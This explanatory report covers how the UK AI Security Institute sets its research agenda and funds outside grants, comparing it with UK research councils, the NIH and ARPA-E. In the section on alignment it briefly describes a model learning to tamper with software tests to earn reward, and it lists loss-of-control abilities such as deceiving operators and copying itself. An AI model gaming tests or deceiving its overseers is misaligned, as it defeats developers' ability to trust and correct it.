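# Government AI safety institutes that write research agendas and fund them

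## What a government AI safety institute is and how research money is usually given out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research office inside the British government that studies the risks of the most capable AI systems. It has published a research agenda, which sets out the problems it thinks are most worth working on, and since 2024 it has run grant schemes that pay outside researchers to work on such problems.

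Most research funders do some of both, but in Britain a panel of scientists who do not work for the funder is usually involved between the two decisions. Because of the kind of body AISI is, no research statute requires it to have such a panel, so how much say outside experts have over its choices depends on its own practice.

### A testing office inside a ministry

Britain founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had announced that April with an initial £100 million. Both sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible for research. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT defined the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden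 advances in AI. It was to do this by evaluating advanced systems, driving basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe, and is not responsible for companies' decisions to release them.

The United States announced its own institute in the same month, and Japan followed. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, treat these three as a first wave with common traits: technical staff, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their core functions are research, standards and cooperation, all built around testing. The paper does not list funding outside research as a separate function.

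Giving grants has become one of four main activities at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff also test leading models before and after companies release them, for instance to see how much a model could help someone mount a cyber attack. They do their own research and advise ministers. At the end of November 2026, the institute's two directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On its website, the institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than £15 million in grant money it can mobilise, and over 100 technical staff.

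Britain put this work in a ministry, DSIT, although it already had research councils, the public bodies that fund most university science. DSIT did not compare the two options in the founding paper, but its reasons for having a state institute explain much of the choice. Companies test their own models to no common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results. Some tests, such as those of whether a model can help with weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also needed people who understood the technology well enough to advise on policy. A research council is poorly placed to meet these needs because it works at arm's length from ministers and mostly through universities. In addition, the Taskforce team was already in DSIT, and leading AI companies had pledged to give the team priority access to their systems.

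In 2023, DSIT planned the institute as a laboratory. It wrote that the institute would "conduct and support" research in promising directions that others had neglected, but it described no grant scheme and no way of choosing grantees. The institute expected "to solicit input from a broad range of partners on its initial research agenda", and the Taskforce's external advisory board would stay on to advise it. DSIT set out no procedure for collecting that input and did not require the institute to follow it.

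Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the ministry that created AISI, in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister. Rishi Sunak had set up DSIT to give science and technology a seat in Cabinet that did not depend on another department's priorities (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Under the changes set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office and science moved to a renamed business department. In September, three ministers specified in a letter that AISI was in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). AISI is now closer to the prime minister and separate from the department responsible for science.

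### What alignment research is

One of AISI's schemes, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend and not attempt harmful actions. Alignment is difficult because developers train models rather than writing out the behaviour they want rule by rule. Training works partly by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, if a developer rewards a model whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests, the model may learn to write working software, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests, which earns the same reward if nobody notices.

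Such a habit is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but it matters more in a system that works unsupervised for days with access to a company's computers. In the founding paper, DSIT listed the abilities that worried it most under "loss of control": deceiving human operators, copying itself, and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. AISI separates alignment from control, a neighbouring field that studies how people can oversee and contain a system that may be somewhat misaligned.

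Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that every existing technical approach to safety still has conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone can rely on it with confidence, and that progress has been slow on problems researchers have known about for years. He described his job as technical work "motivated by policy" and spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe.

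Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches deserve any effort, so a funder's list of priorities matters more than it would in a field that agrees on what works. In such a field, the list mainly divides money among established methods. In alignment, whoever writes the list also has to choose which disputed methods to support.

### How a research council gives out money

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is a public body that brings together Britain's seven research councils, the business-innovation agency Innovate UK, and Research England, which funds English universities. The councils give out grants in roughly six steps: they set priorities, draft a call for proposals, sift the applications, have experts review those that remain, award the money and monitor the funded work.

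Ministers and the funder share the first step. Under DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025), the Secretary of State takes UKRI's advice, then decides overall budgets and strategic priorities and approves UKRI's strategy. The minister also decides on specific spending that exceeds UKRI's delegated limits or has significant policy implications. The councils make their own plans within those bounds. Researchers also have a large share in this step because many schemes are "applicant-led", meaning the council offers money across a broad field and applicants bring their own questions. In "targeted" schemes, the council names the topic. AISI publishes an agenda and attaches money to it, which resembles a targeted scheme.

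Council staff then write the funding call, a public invitation to apply that sets out the scope, rules and criteria. They publish the criteria before the deadline so that everyone competes on the same terms.

Sifting is the removal of weak or unsuitable applications before the full assessment. Council staff have traditionally done little more at this stage than check that an application is eligible and within scope. That is changing because there are so many applications. UKRI is making more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a scheme assess one another's proposals. In a package of measures starting in October 2026, it is also testing an initial triage by its own staff. The triage is the more significant change for the balance between funder and outside experts, because staff could reject an application that no outside scientist has read.

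Outsiders normally take part in funding decisions as expert reviewers. According to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, applicant-led proposals usually go first to individual specialists in Britain or abroad, who judge each one against the published criteria, typically without comparing it with competing proposals. The applicant can respond to their comments. A moderating panel then reads the proposal, the reviews and the response, and agrees a score. Targeted schemes usually skip the individual reviews. Instead, members of an assessment panel score each application separately, then meet to agree a common score.

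Much therefore depends on who sits on the panel. One council, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), consults researchers in the field about membership and usually calls for nominations first, according to its *Peer reviews*. Assessors must disclose any personal or commercial interest that might affect a decision, then remove or manage it. UKRI warns them that even a perceived competing interest can damage its own reputation.

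The council formally decides which applications to fund. At the Arts and Humanities Research Council, for example, the panel ranks the applications and submits the list as a recommendation. UKRI now prefers to group applications into three tiers, giving priority to the first and excluding the third. When the middle tier has more good proposals than the remaining money can fund, UKRI may use banding, a lottery or "strategic allocation", which means choosing proposals that serve the scheme's aims. The funder therefore has some discretion, but only among proposals that outside experts have already judged worth funding.

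The council also monitors the grants, and grant holders report to it on what they spent and found. UKRI's chief executive answers to Parliament for the money, and the National Audit Office (2025), which audits public spending, has examined how well UKRI uses its grants and how much it learns from them. The auditors could draw on three earlier independent reviews, which covered UKRI itself, the wider research landscape and research bureaucracy.

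A research council also writes calls and signs awards, but it mostly leaves judging the proposals to outside reviewers and panels. This provides much of the "separation of duties and accountability" that UKRI lists among its principles of assessment.

### The Haldane principle, and whom it binds

In British science policy, the idea behind these arrangements is known as the Haldane principle. In its popular form, it holds that researchers, not politicians, should decide how to spend research money. It is named after Richard Burdon Haldane, who chaired a committee on the machinery of government that reported in 1918. The committee distinguished between state-funded research that departments needed for their own work, which they would supervise, and research of general use, which would go to autonomous councils free of political and administrative pressure. The protection therefore did not cover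 a ministry's own research, even at the beginning.

Parliament put a narrower form of the principle into law almost a century later. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* concerns "decisions on individual research proposals", which leaves budgets and the choice of fields to government. Under the Act's definition, it is best to make these decisions after someone has evaluated how good the proposals are and what effect they are likely to have, and peer review is one example of a suitable evaluation. The definition does not require that the evaluators come from outside the funding body, or that the funder accept their ranking.

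Section 103 requires the Secretary of State to "have regard to" the principle when deciding whether to make a grant to UKRI under section 101, when setting the terms of that grant, and when giving UKRI a direction under section 102. The duty applies only where the grant or direction concerns the work of the research councils. DSIT confirmed in the framework document that the principle does not cover Innovate UK. A duty to have regard is also fairly light in British law, since a minister must consider the principle but may depart from it for good reason.

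The councils describe their obligations in stronger terms than section 103 does. In *What happens after you submit your proposal*, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which covers computer science, tells applicants that it has a "legal duty" to decide on each application only after an independent assessment, and that UKRI's research funding must adhere to the Haldane principle. Section 103 does not mention independence.

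The principle does not apply to AISI on either reading. The institute has no statute of its own and was a directorate of DSIT before it became part of the Cabinet Office. Grants from its own budget are not made under section 101 and involve no research council function. Section 103 would matter only if ministers routed the money through a council. AISI must follow the general rules on public spending, under which a senior official answers to Parliament for propriety and value for money, but those rules do not require outside scientists to choose the projects. If AISI sends proposals to external reviewers, it does so under a policy that it could change without going to Parliament.

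### Doing the research or paying for it

AISI can assign its own staff to a problem or pay someone else to work on it. In-house work suits questions that depend on confidential access, such as tests of a model that a company has not yet released. Managers can also redirect their own researchers within a week if the technology changes, which is hard to do with a university team halfway through a grant.

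Grants support people who would never join the civil service, such as professors with their own laboratories, mathematicians who want to spend a year on a single problem, and researchers in other countries. They also let a funder back several competing approaches at once without hiring a team for each. But the funder gives up much of its control after the award, so it has to explain to strangers in writing, before making the award, what it wants and why. One way to do this is to publish a research agenda.

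AISI is not the only body that both does research and funds it. UKRI has powers to do both, and the Medical Research Council has long run its own laboratories alongside its grants to universities. People who work on a problem every day know where the work is stuck, can write a more exact call than a generalist official could, and can tell a serious proposal from a fluent one. But they also have their own methods to defend, and may see the gaps in their own approach more clearly than the merits of someone else's. An applicant who thinks the whole agenda is mistaken has to argue this to the people who wrote it. An outside panel gives such an applicant another reader, but the call has already fixed what counts as relevant by the time the panel meets. Some funders deliberately accept this risk by using the programme director model, in which one expert both writes the call and judges the proposals.

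## What earlier research funders show about combining the two roles

When a funder's own specialists set the priorities and choose the grantees, the funder benefits from their knowledge of the problem. The specialists can act fast because they have no committee to persuade, and they can steer a stalled project because they understand why it stalled. However, they may favor their own methods.

Applicants who know what the funder wants may also tailor their proposals to it and hold back better ideas. A mistake in the agenda affects every award made under it, and the people best able to spot the mistake are the ones who made it.

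Economists have tested individual steps in these arguments, mostly at two American agencies, but nobody appears to have split a field at random between a funder that combines the roles and one that separates them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, leaves most choices of topic to applicants and most judgements to outside scientists. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds new energy technology, deliberately gives both jobs to the same person.

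### Do experts favour work like their own?

Danielle Li studied this question using NIH records in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias. The method and figures below come from an earlier full draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013).

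Li studied the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, worth $1.7 million on average over three to five years. A standing committee of working scientists scores the applications in its area. An NIH institute then funds them in order of score until its money runs out, departing from that order in fewer than four percent of cases. The committee's judgement therefore largely determines which applications are funded.

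Li's sample included 93,558 applications from 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005. About a quarter of the applications succeeded. For each application, Li knew which reviewers had attended the meeting. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

This measure has a flaw, since everyone cites better scientists more. Li addressed it by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. "Permanent" members serve four-year terms at the NIH, while temporary members come in as needed. Permanent members typically take on eight to ten applications at a meeting, against one or two for temporary members, and have more influence. But the two groups are much alike as scientists, and often they are the same people in different years. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been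 cited by the same number of reviewers, and checked whether those cited by more permanent members did better.

Li also needed to measure the quality of the rejected proposals. This was possible because reviewers expect so much preliminary evidence for an R01 that many applicants have nearly finished the research when they apply, and they publish it with or without the grant. She matched the title of each application to articles that the applicant published within a year of the review, and used later citations to those articles to measure quality.

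She could then separate the effects of bias and expertise. Bias raises an applicant's chances regardless of the proposal's quality. Expertise ties those chances more closely to quality, which helps good proposals and hurts poor ones.

Suppose applicants A and B submit equally good proposals to the same committee and have similar records. One permanent member of the committee has cited A, and one temporary member has cited B. The average chance of success is 21.4 percent. Bias adds 0.49 percentage points to A's chance, raising it to about 21.9 percent if A is otherwise an average applicant.

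B's proposal would need about 73 more future citations to make up the 0.49-point difference, because every 100 extra citations raise the chance of funding by 0.67 points for an applicant in B's position. The standard deviation of quality in Li's data, the usual measure of how widely proposals differ, was 302 citations, so the favour to A is worth about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Expertise affects how strongly the committee responds to a change in quality. An extra 100 citations raise A's chance by 1.09 points (0.67 plus 0.42), so if both proposals improve by 302 citations, A's chance rises by 3.3 points and B's by only 2.0. The committee responds about 60 percent more strongly to quality when a permanent member knows the applicant's work, which hurts A if A's proposal is weak.

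To see which effect was larger, Li recalculated the decisions as if the permanent members had no connection to any applicant. She subtracted both effects from each applicant's chances, ranked the applicants again, and gave the same number of awards at each meeting to those at the top. The outcome changed for about 2,500 applications. The number of winners connected to a reviewer fell by 4.5 percent, and the new set of grants yielded two to three percent fewer citations and publications. The real grants had cost more than $34 billion, so at the same cost per citation, the loss is worth roughly $700 million to $1 billion.

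That modestly supports letting insiders judge, but Li found much larger differences between committees. An application one standard deviation higher in quality was 6.3 percent more likely to succeed at the median committee and 13.3 percent more likely at a committee at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better proposals were less likely to win. Ignoring the reviewers' connections only lowered the median from 6.3 to 4.7 percent. Who judges seems to matter more than how close they are to the applicants.

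Reviewers can also be harsher on work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a university and assigned evaluators to proposals at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. Perhaps experts see more of the flaws in familiar work. A funder's staff could as easily be too hard on proposals in their own field as too soft.

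Li's estimate also leaves out people who never applied. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she compared a clubby field to an "old boys club" that a student from a minority or a rural university might decide not to enter. She also told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias put less effort into their work and applications years before any committee meets. A study of submitted applications cannot measure either effect.

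### When the adviser is also the decider

Another reason not to treat the NIH result as support for combining the two roles is that Li's reviewers advised a committee, which in her model of the process can ignore their advice.

In the model, a committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality exceeds U, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer from the applicant's own area can judge that quality better, but gains a private benefit, B, if the project goes ahead. The reviewer therefore recommends any project whose expected quality exceeds U minus B.

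If U is 60 on a scale of 100 and B is 10, the reviewer recommends every project in the area that looks better than 50. The reviewer recommends those between 50 and 60 only because of bias, and the committee cannot tell them from the good ones. While B is small, the committee still follows the advice, because the benefit of the reviewer's knowledge outweighs the harm of funding an occasional poor project. Once B passes a certain level, the advice is no longer worth following, so the committee ignores it and funds nothing in the area.

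This last step protects the funder from a very biased expert. It depends on a committee separate from the reviewer, because nobody discounts the advice when one person both advises and decides. With a B of 30, everything above 30 would get through.

The NIH also dilutes each reviewer's preferences. The average meeting in Li's data had 30 reviewers, two of whom had cited the typical applicant. NIH conflict rules barred the applicant's co-authors, colleagues and former advisers from the discussion and the vote. Li therefore measured the intellectual sympathy that remained in a large committee after people with these personal ties were excluded. An office of a dozen specialists who wrote the funding call may have much more of it.

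### Do applicants bend towards the list?

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) found that money does not easily move scientists from one topic to another, contrary to what the worry about applicants assumes. He studied the NIH, which issues targeted calls, known as "requests for applications", besides its open grants. Myers compared each call with scientists' earlier work and estimated how this similarity and the money available affected their decisions to apply. His model accounted for scientists also considering how many rivals a call would attract.

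Getting scientists to work on even slightly different topics took a lot of money. According to an abstract of Myers's earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the NIH had to offer four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference. These figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) illustrates a small shift with a researcher who switches from developing a vaccine for one virus to developing one for another, using the same animals and approach.

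The similarity between scientists' past work and the funding call affected whether they applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the most similar one percent had about 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile.

So a funder's list of priorities mostly affects which researchers apply and only slightly changes what they work on. This somewhat eases the concern that a powerful funder will pull a whole field off course, but it also skews the applications. Scientists who think the list is wrong, or whose work is some way from it, tend not to apply. The funder then sees applications that fit its list and can mistake them for evidence that the field shares its priorities.

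Myers compared calls with scientists' past work, so his result concerns real changes of research direction. Applicants can also borrow the funder's vocabulary without changing their research. This takes almost no effort, and we cannot tell from his data how common it is. An expert who wrote the call is probably harder to fool this way than a generalist, which favours combining the roles.

The evidence is less clear on whether targeted calls are worth their cost. In the draft, Myers judged that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits. In the published version he was more favourable, concluding that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. Dinerstein's summary of the draft adds that many winners returned to their main interests when the money ended. A funder that hopes to build a lasting field with one round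 of grants should probably expect the same.

### Programme directors at ARPA and ARPA-E

The programme director model comes from the American military. President Eisenhower's government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its purpose was to "prevent technological surprise" (quoted in Fuchs 2019, *ARPA*). The British institute's founders used nearly the same words 65 years later. Fuchs contrasts ARPA with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, founded in 1953, as opposite ways to pay for ambitious research. The Hughes institute lets its scientists follow their own ideas, while ARPA gives the power to its programme staff.

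Congress later copied the design for an energy agency, ARPA-E. Its programme directors serve renewable three-year terms, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Each develops a narrow, time-limited programme. Under the U.S. Code, the programme director is responsible for setting the programme's research goals, including through workshops and talks with outside experts, and for publicising them. According to ExecutiveGov, Jennifer Gerbi, a senior official at the agency, told an interviewer that the programme director "decides what problem to solve and why", though colleagues test the idea several times before the agency takes it up.

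The same director then recommends which proposals to fund. Outside experts review and score the proposals, but the agency does not have to follow their ranking. Britain debated whether to copy this model, for instance in Policy Exchange's *Visions of ARPA*, and then created its own agency, ARIA. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme works this way.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used ARPA-E's internal selection data to compare the projects that directors chose with the ones that a strict ranking by reviewers' scores would have produced. Directors tended to use their freedom to pick proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers had called "creative".

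One proposal might get scores of 4, 4 and 4 out of five from its three reviewers, and another 5, 5 and 2. Both average 4, so they would rank equally. But a director who wants a breakthrough may well choose the second because two of its reviewers are enthusiastic, even though the third is sceptical, and may even choose it over a proposal with a slightly higher average. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in the projects' short-term performance from such choices.

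Other studies suggest why an ordinary panel would struggle to do the same. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing those of others. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. In a panel discussion, the lone sceptic in the example may therefore lead the two enthusiasts to lower their scores. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined renewals of NIH grants and found that riskier projects were less likely to be renewed.

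Goldstein and Kearney's result is the best evidence in favour of combining the roles, but it measures short-term performance, which is a poor test of projects that a director picked because they might pay off hugely in fifteen years. More importantly, ARPA-E's directors had outside reviewers' scores in front of them when they departed from the ranking. The agency also kept the data, without which two outsiders could not have studied those departures later. A funder that skips external scores gives its directors the same discretion but has no record against which to check their choices.

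The model also suits some fields better than others. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that it belongs in "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. A technology on a nascent S-curve is still in the slow early stage, when nobody knows which approach will take off. An innovation system is inefficient when promising ideas fail to reach the people who could pay for them or use them.

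Alignment research seems to meet the first two conditions. It has a practical goal, and Geoffrey Irving says every technical approach still has milestones to pass before anyone can rely on it. The inefficiency condition is harder to judge, because AI companies already employ many of the field's researchers. A programme director adds the most on questions those companies have little reason to study.

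### When the list itself is wrong

None of these studies measures how an error in a funder's priorities spreads through its awards. The argument is mainly about risk, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose each research agenda has a 30 percent chance of resting on a bad assumption that would ruin every project under it. On average, three of a funder's ten awards would fail for this reason, whether they all followed one agenda or each followed its own independent one. But the chance that all ten would fail is 30 percent with one agenda and about six in a million (0.3^10) with ten.

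Real agendas fall somewhere in between, since the problems on a long list don't all succeed or fail together. But they often share assumptions, for instance about how future AI systems will work, and the people who wrote the list may not notice which assumptions are shared.

History offers some indirect evidence. Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that funders who targeted biomedical research mostly did so by disease, and that some diseases now receive much more money than others relative to the harm they do. The leading figures in a field can also unintentionally keep it from changing. *Off the beaten path*, a study of scientists who broaden their research, cites work by Azoulay and others showing that after life scientists died unexpectedly at the height of their careers, researchers from outside their fields were more likely to enter and succeed.

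ARPA-E's designers built in a partial remedy. Roughly every three years, the agency issues an open call for proposals on any problem within its broad mission. Gerbi said this helps it to discover "areas that we had no idea existed". ARPA-E's *Vision OPEN 2024* (2024) offered about $150 million, with awards of between $250,000 and $10 million, and let applicants reply to reviewers' comments. Turnover also helps, because a director's favourite assumption loses its backer when the director's term ends, and a successor has a strong incentive to start something new.

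Separating the roles gives a second person the chance to object, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the results. At the NIH, separate bodies score and fund proposals, but the agency destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting and never published the final ones. Li had to combine attendance lists, application files and publication databases before she could see that some committees had preferred worse proposals from meeting to meeting. A combined funder that published its scores and decisions might be easier to correct than a divided one that kept them secret.

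### A small field with few reviewers

Close expertise is probably valuable for judging alignment proposals too, and may matter even more there. In one of her checks, Li followed the same applicants from one meeting to another and found that quality had almost no bearing on whether they won, except when someone on the committee had cited their work. If a biomedical committee depends that much on members who know the applicants' work, a panel of general computer scientists would presumably struggle to rank alignment proposals.

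The safeguards transfer less well to AI safety because the field is small. The NIH draws on thousands of scientists, so it can exclude an applicant's co-authors and colleagues and still find enough specialist reviewers. AI safety has a few hundred active researchers, many of whom have worked at the same few companies and institutes, so the same rule could exclude most of the people who understand the proposal. The funder then has to choose between experts with conflicts of interest and outsiders, or look for reviewers in neighbouring subjects such as cryptography or economics. ARPA's practice of replacing directors every few years may also help less in a small field, because the next director may be a former colleague of the last one and share the same view of what matters.

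Reviewers' small preferences matter more when a scheme funds a smaller share of its applications. Around a quarter of the applications in Li's sample succeeded, whereas the NIH now funds 10 percent, according to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?* If bias still added 0.49 percentage points to an average applicant's chances, that would be a relative increase of about five percent, compared with 2.3 percent in Li's data.

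Persuading researchers to change topic could take more or less money in a young field than Myers found. Few researchers have past work that matches the funder's agenda, so most of the people a funder wants work on distant topics, and money is least effective at attracting them. But Myers studied scientists who ran biomedical laboratories, and a mathematician who changes topic has no animals or equipment to replace. Nobody has estimated the cost for mathematicians or computer scientists. If it is high for them too, a funder would do better to spend on students and early-career researchers, who have less to give up.

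The measure of success is the hardest thing to carry over from these funders. Li could count citations across tens of thousands of applications, but she warned that citations partly reflect who is already established. In a small field dominated by one school of thought, its members cite each other, so a funder that favoured them would look like a good judge. ARPA-E can fall back on physical tests, such as whether a battery holds its charge. Alignment has no equivalent test for its central problem, because the systems that researchers most want to make safe do not exist yet. A government institute that funds a few dozen projects could misjudge its priorities for years before the results gave it reason to suspect a mistake.

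## Two grant schemes and then a published agenda, 2024 to May 2025

AISI announced its first grant scheme for outside researchers, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, in May 2024 and opened a second, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025. It published its institute-wide research agenda, which listed the research it wanted, on 6 May 2025, almost a year after announcing the first scheme.

A funder usually decides what it wants before it asks for proposals. AISI had a good reason to ask for proposals first in its first scheme, because it was entering a field it did not know well and hoped applicants would tell it what mattered. That reason does not apply to the Challenge Fund, which mostly covered problems AISI's staff were already working on.

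### Grants for the systems around the models

Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge of DSIT, announced the first scheme on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. She promised up to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Until then, AISI had mostly studied how people could misuse AI models and how the models could cause harm by accident. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published the same day, argued that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure the models operate in. Officials wanted research on this to start before companies deployed more advanced models.

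By "systemic" safety, AISI meant protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of using AI, as opposed to making the models themselves safer. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the distinction with AI-generated misinformation. Projects to build people's trust in legitimate digital content, even where AI output is often unreliable, were in scope, but training a model to make fewer factual errors was not. The same distinction applied to research on cyber attacks. AISI already tested how much a model could help an attacker, and the grants could now fund research into how well critical infrastructure would withstand the attack, according to AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*.

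AISI gave example topics from ten sectors, including schools, courts, farming and transport, and added five themes that cut across them. Applicants might study how insurers could price the risk of a rare but enormous AI catastrophe, how a bank should prepare for the sudden loss of an AI system it relies on, or how to identify and log the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks online with little supervision.

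AISI gave applicants a detailed example of a good problem statement. Chatbots were giving more and more legal and medical advice, but public bodies did not know how much people used it. They also had no standard measure of how much reliance was appropriate, and no detailed scenarios of how the advice might affect the legal and medical systems as a whole.

All of this concerned the next two to five years. AISI told applicants it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

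The breadth was deliberate. The first goal listed in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) was to "crowdsource ideas" about the problems AI would cause, how to measure them and which remedies to try first. AISI also hoped to find research groups it had overlooked or underestimated. It would judge the first phase mainly by whether the projects suggested good directions for larger grants later and whether the grantees reached a shared understanding of the field. AISI was paying partly to find out what its priorities should be. ARPA-E holds its open calls for a similar reason.

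AISI's own people still had some influence over the topics. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the programme, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The first of AISI's example questions cites a 2018 paper with Avin as its lead author. An expert's view of a field usually enters a funding call this way, and there is nothing improper in it. In the launch post, AISI also thanked UKRI and "multiple external researchers" for contributions and feedback, but it did not name the researchers or explain what they had changed.

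### How 300 applications became 20 grants

Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the competition for AISI. The call opened in October 2024 and closed on 26 November, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Project leads had to be based in Britain but could work for a university, business, charity or public body. Up to 30 percent of a grant could go to partners abroad. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first.

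More than 300 applications arrived. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 external reviewers cut them to 82, which a panel of experts then assessed on merit and potential impact. Siân John, the chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC, chaired the panel. AISI made the final selection of 20, fewer than one in 15 of the original applications.

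AISI had promised in the FAQ that all first-stage assessors would come from outside both AISI and UKRI. It had also warned that it might fill part of the shortlist by lottery, but it did not mention one when it announced the results.

This process is very close to a research council's until the last step, choosing what to fund. At that step, a council mostly follows its panel's ranking or tiers, whereas AISI committed to choosing based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives", which AISI had set.

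The freedom this gave AISI depends on how many of the 82 proposals the panel thought worth funding. AISI had little left to decide if the panel backed 25, but made most of the choice itself if the panel backed 60. AISI left the number and the panel's ranking out of its announcement, so outsiders cannot compare its choices with the panel's the way Goldstein and Kearney could at ARPA-E.

Some freedom at this stage is reasonable. The 20 best-scoring proposals might all have been about hospitals, and a funder exploring a new field would want to fund a range of topics. AISI stressed the variety of the projects when it announced them. But the same freedom would also have let its staff prefer proposals that suited their own view of the field, and the published information is equally consistent with either explanation.

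### What the projects study

A university is the first organisation listed for 17 of the 20 projects. The other three belong to the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, and Newton's Tree, whose project is on overseeing language models in clinical use. In May 2024 the government had named the Turing Institute as a partner in the scheme, alongside UKRI. By October, AISI listed only the two UKRI bodies as partners, and researchers at the Turing Institute applied for a grant and won one.

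Their project examines how people could use AI to spread disinformation during a security incident, and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology studies the threat to privacy from models that can work out where someone took a photograph. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads work on what employees need to counter AI risks in the workplace. A group at Ulster University looks at AI agents in judicial decisions.

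Several grants fund research on how multiple AI agents interact. A Leeds team studies cooperation among agents in telecoms, and Yali Du at King's College London evaluates how well groups of generative agents cooperate. An Edinburgh team puts agents into competitive and cooperative games. One concern behind this work is collusion. For example, agents that set prices for rival firms might learn to keep prices high without being designed to.

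A few of the projects don't fit AISI's definition well. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, won a grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Chang is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. AISI seems to have had this project in mind when it described work on improving how AI systems make decisions, which is a change to the AI itself. Another Oxford team is working on how to evaluate and certify agents that operate a computer. Either project could be classed as model safety. The reviewers and AISI apparently interpreted "systemic" broadly, which fits a scheme meant to discover what the field contained.

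### The second phase

These were seed grants, worth up to £200,000 each for 12 months. AISI planned to follow them "in future rounds with more substantial awards", according to the call reprinted in *AI Safety Institute*, a page by C2D3, a Cambridge University data-science centre. AISI expected the results of the first phase to guide its choices in the second.

The second phase does not appear to have taken place. In the spring of 2025, AISI's *Grants* page described the scheme's objectives in the past tense and gave no date for another round. AISI later made larger awards through the Alignment Project, which offers up to £1 million per project but funds research on a different subject. The 20 seed grants, at £200,000 apiece, cost no more than £4 million, less than half the sum Donelan had announced. The rest was presumably meant for the later rounds.

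This delay matters because the first phase was supposed to help set priorities for the second. The projects cannot have done much to shape the May 2025 agenda either, since they were due to receive their money only that February and had most of their 12 months left. The 300 applications might have helped by showing what British researchers worried about, but the agenda does not mention them.

### From safety to security

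On 14 February 2025, as the first scheme reached its award stage, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government wanted a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by the technology trade body techUK.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, treats the change as a real loss of scope. It counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards narrower national security concerns. It also rates the institute's legitimacy as "strained", partly because a ministerial decision created the institute.

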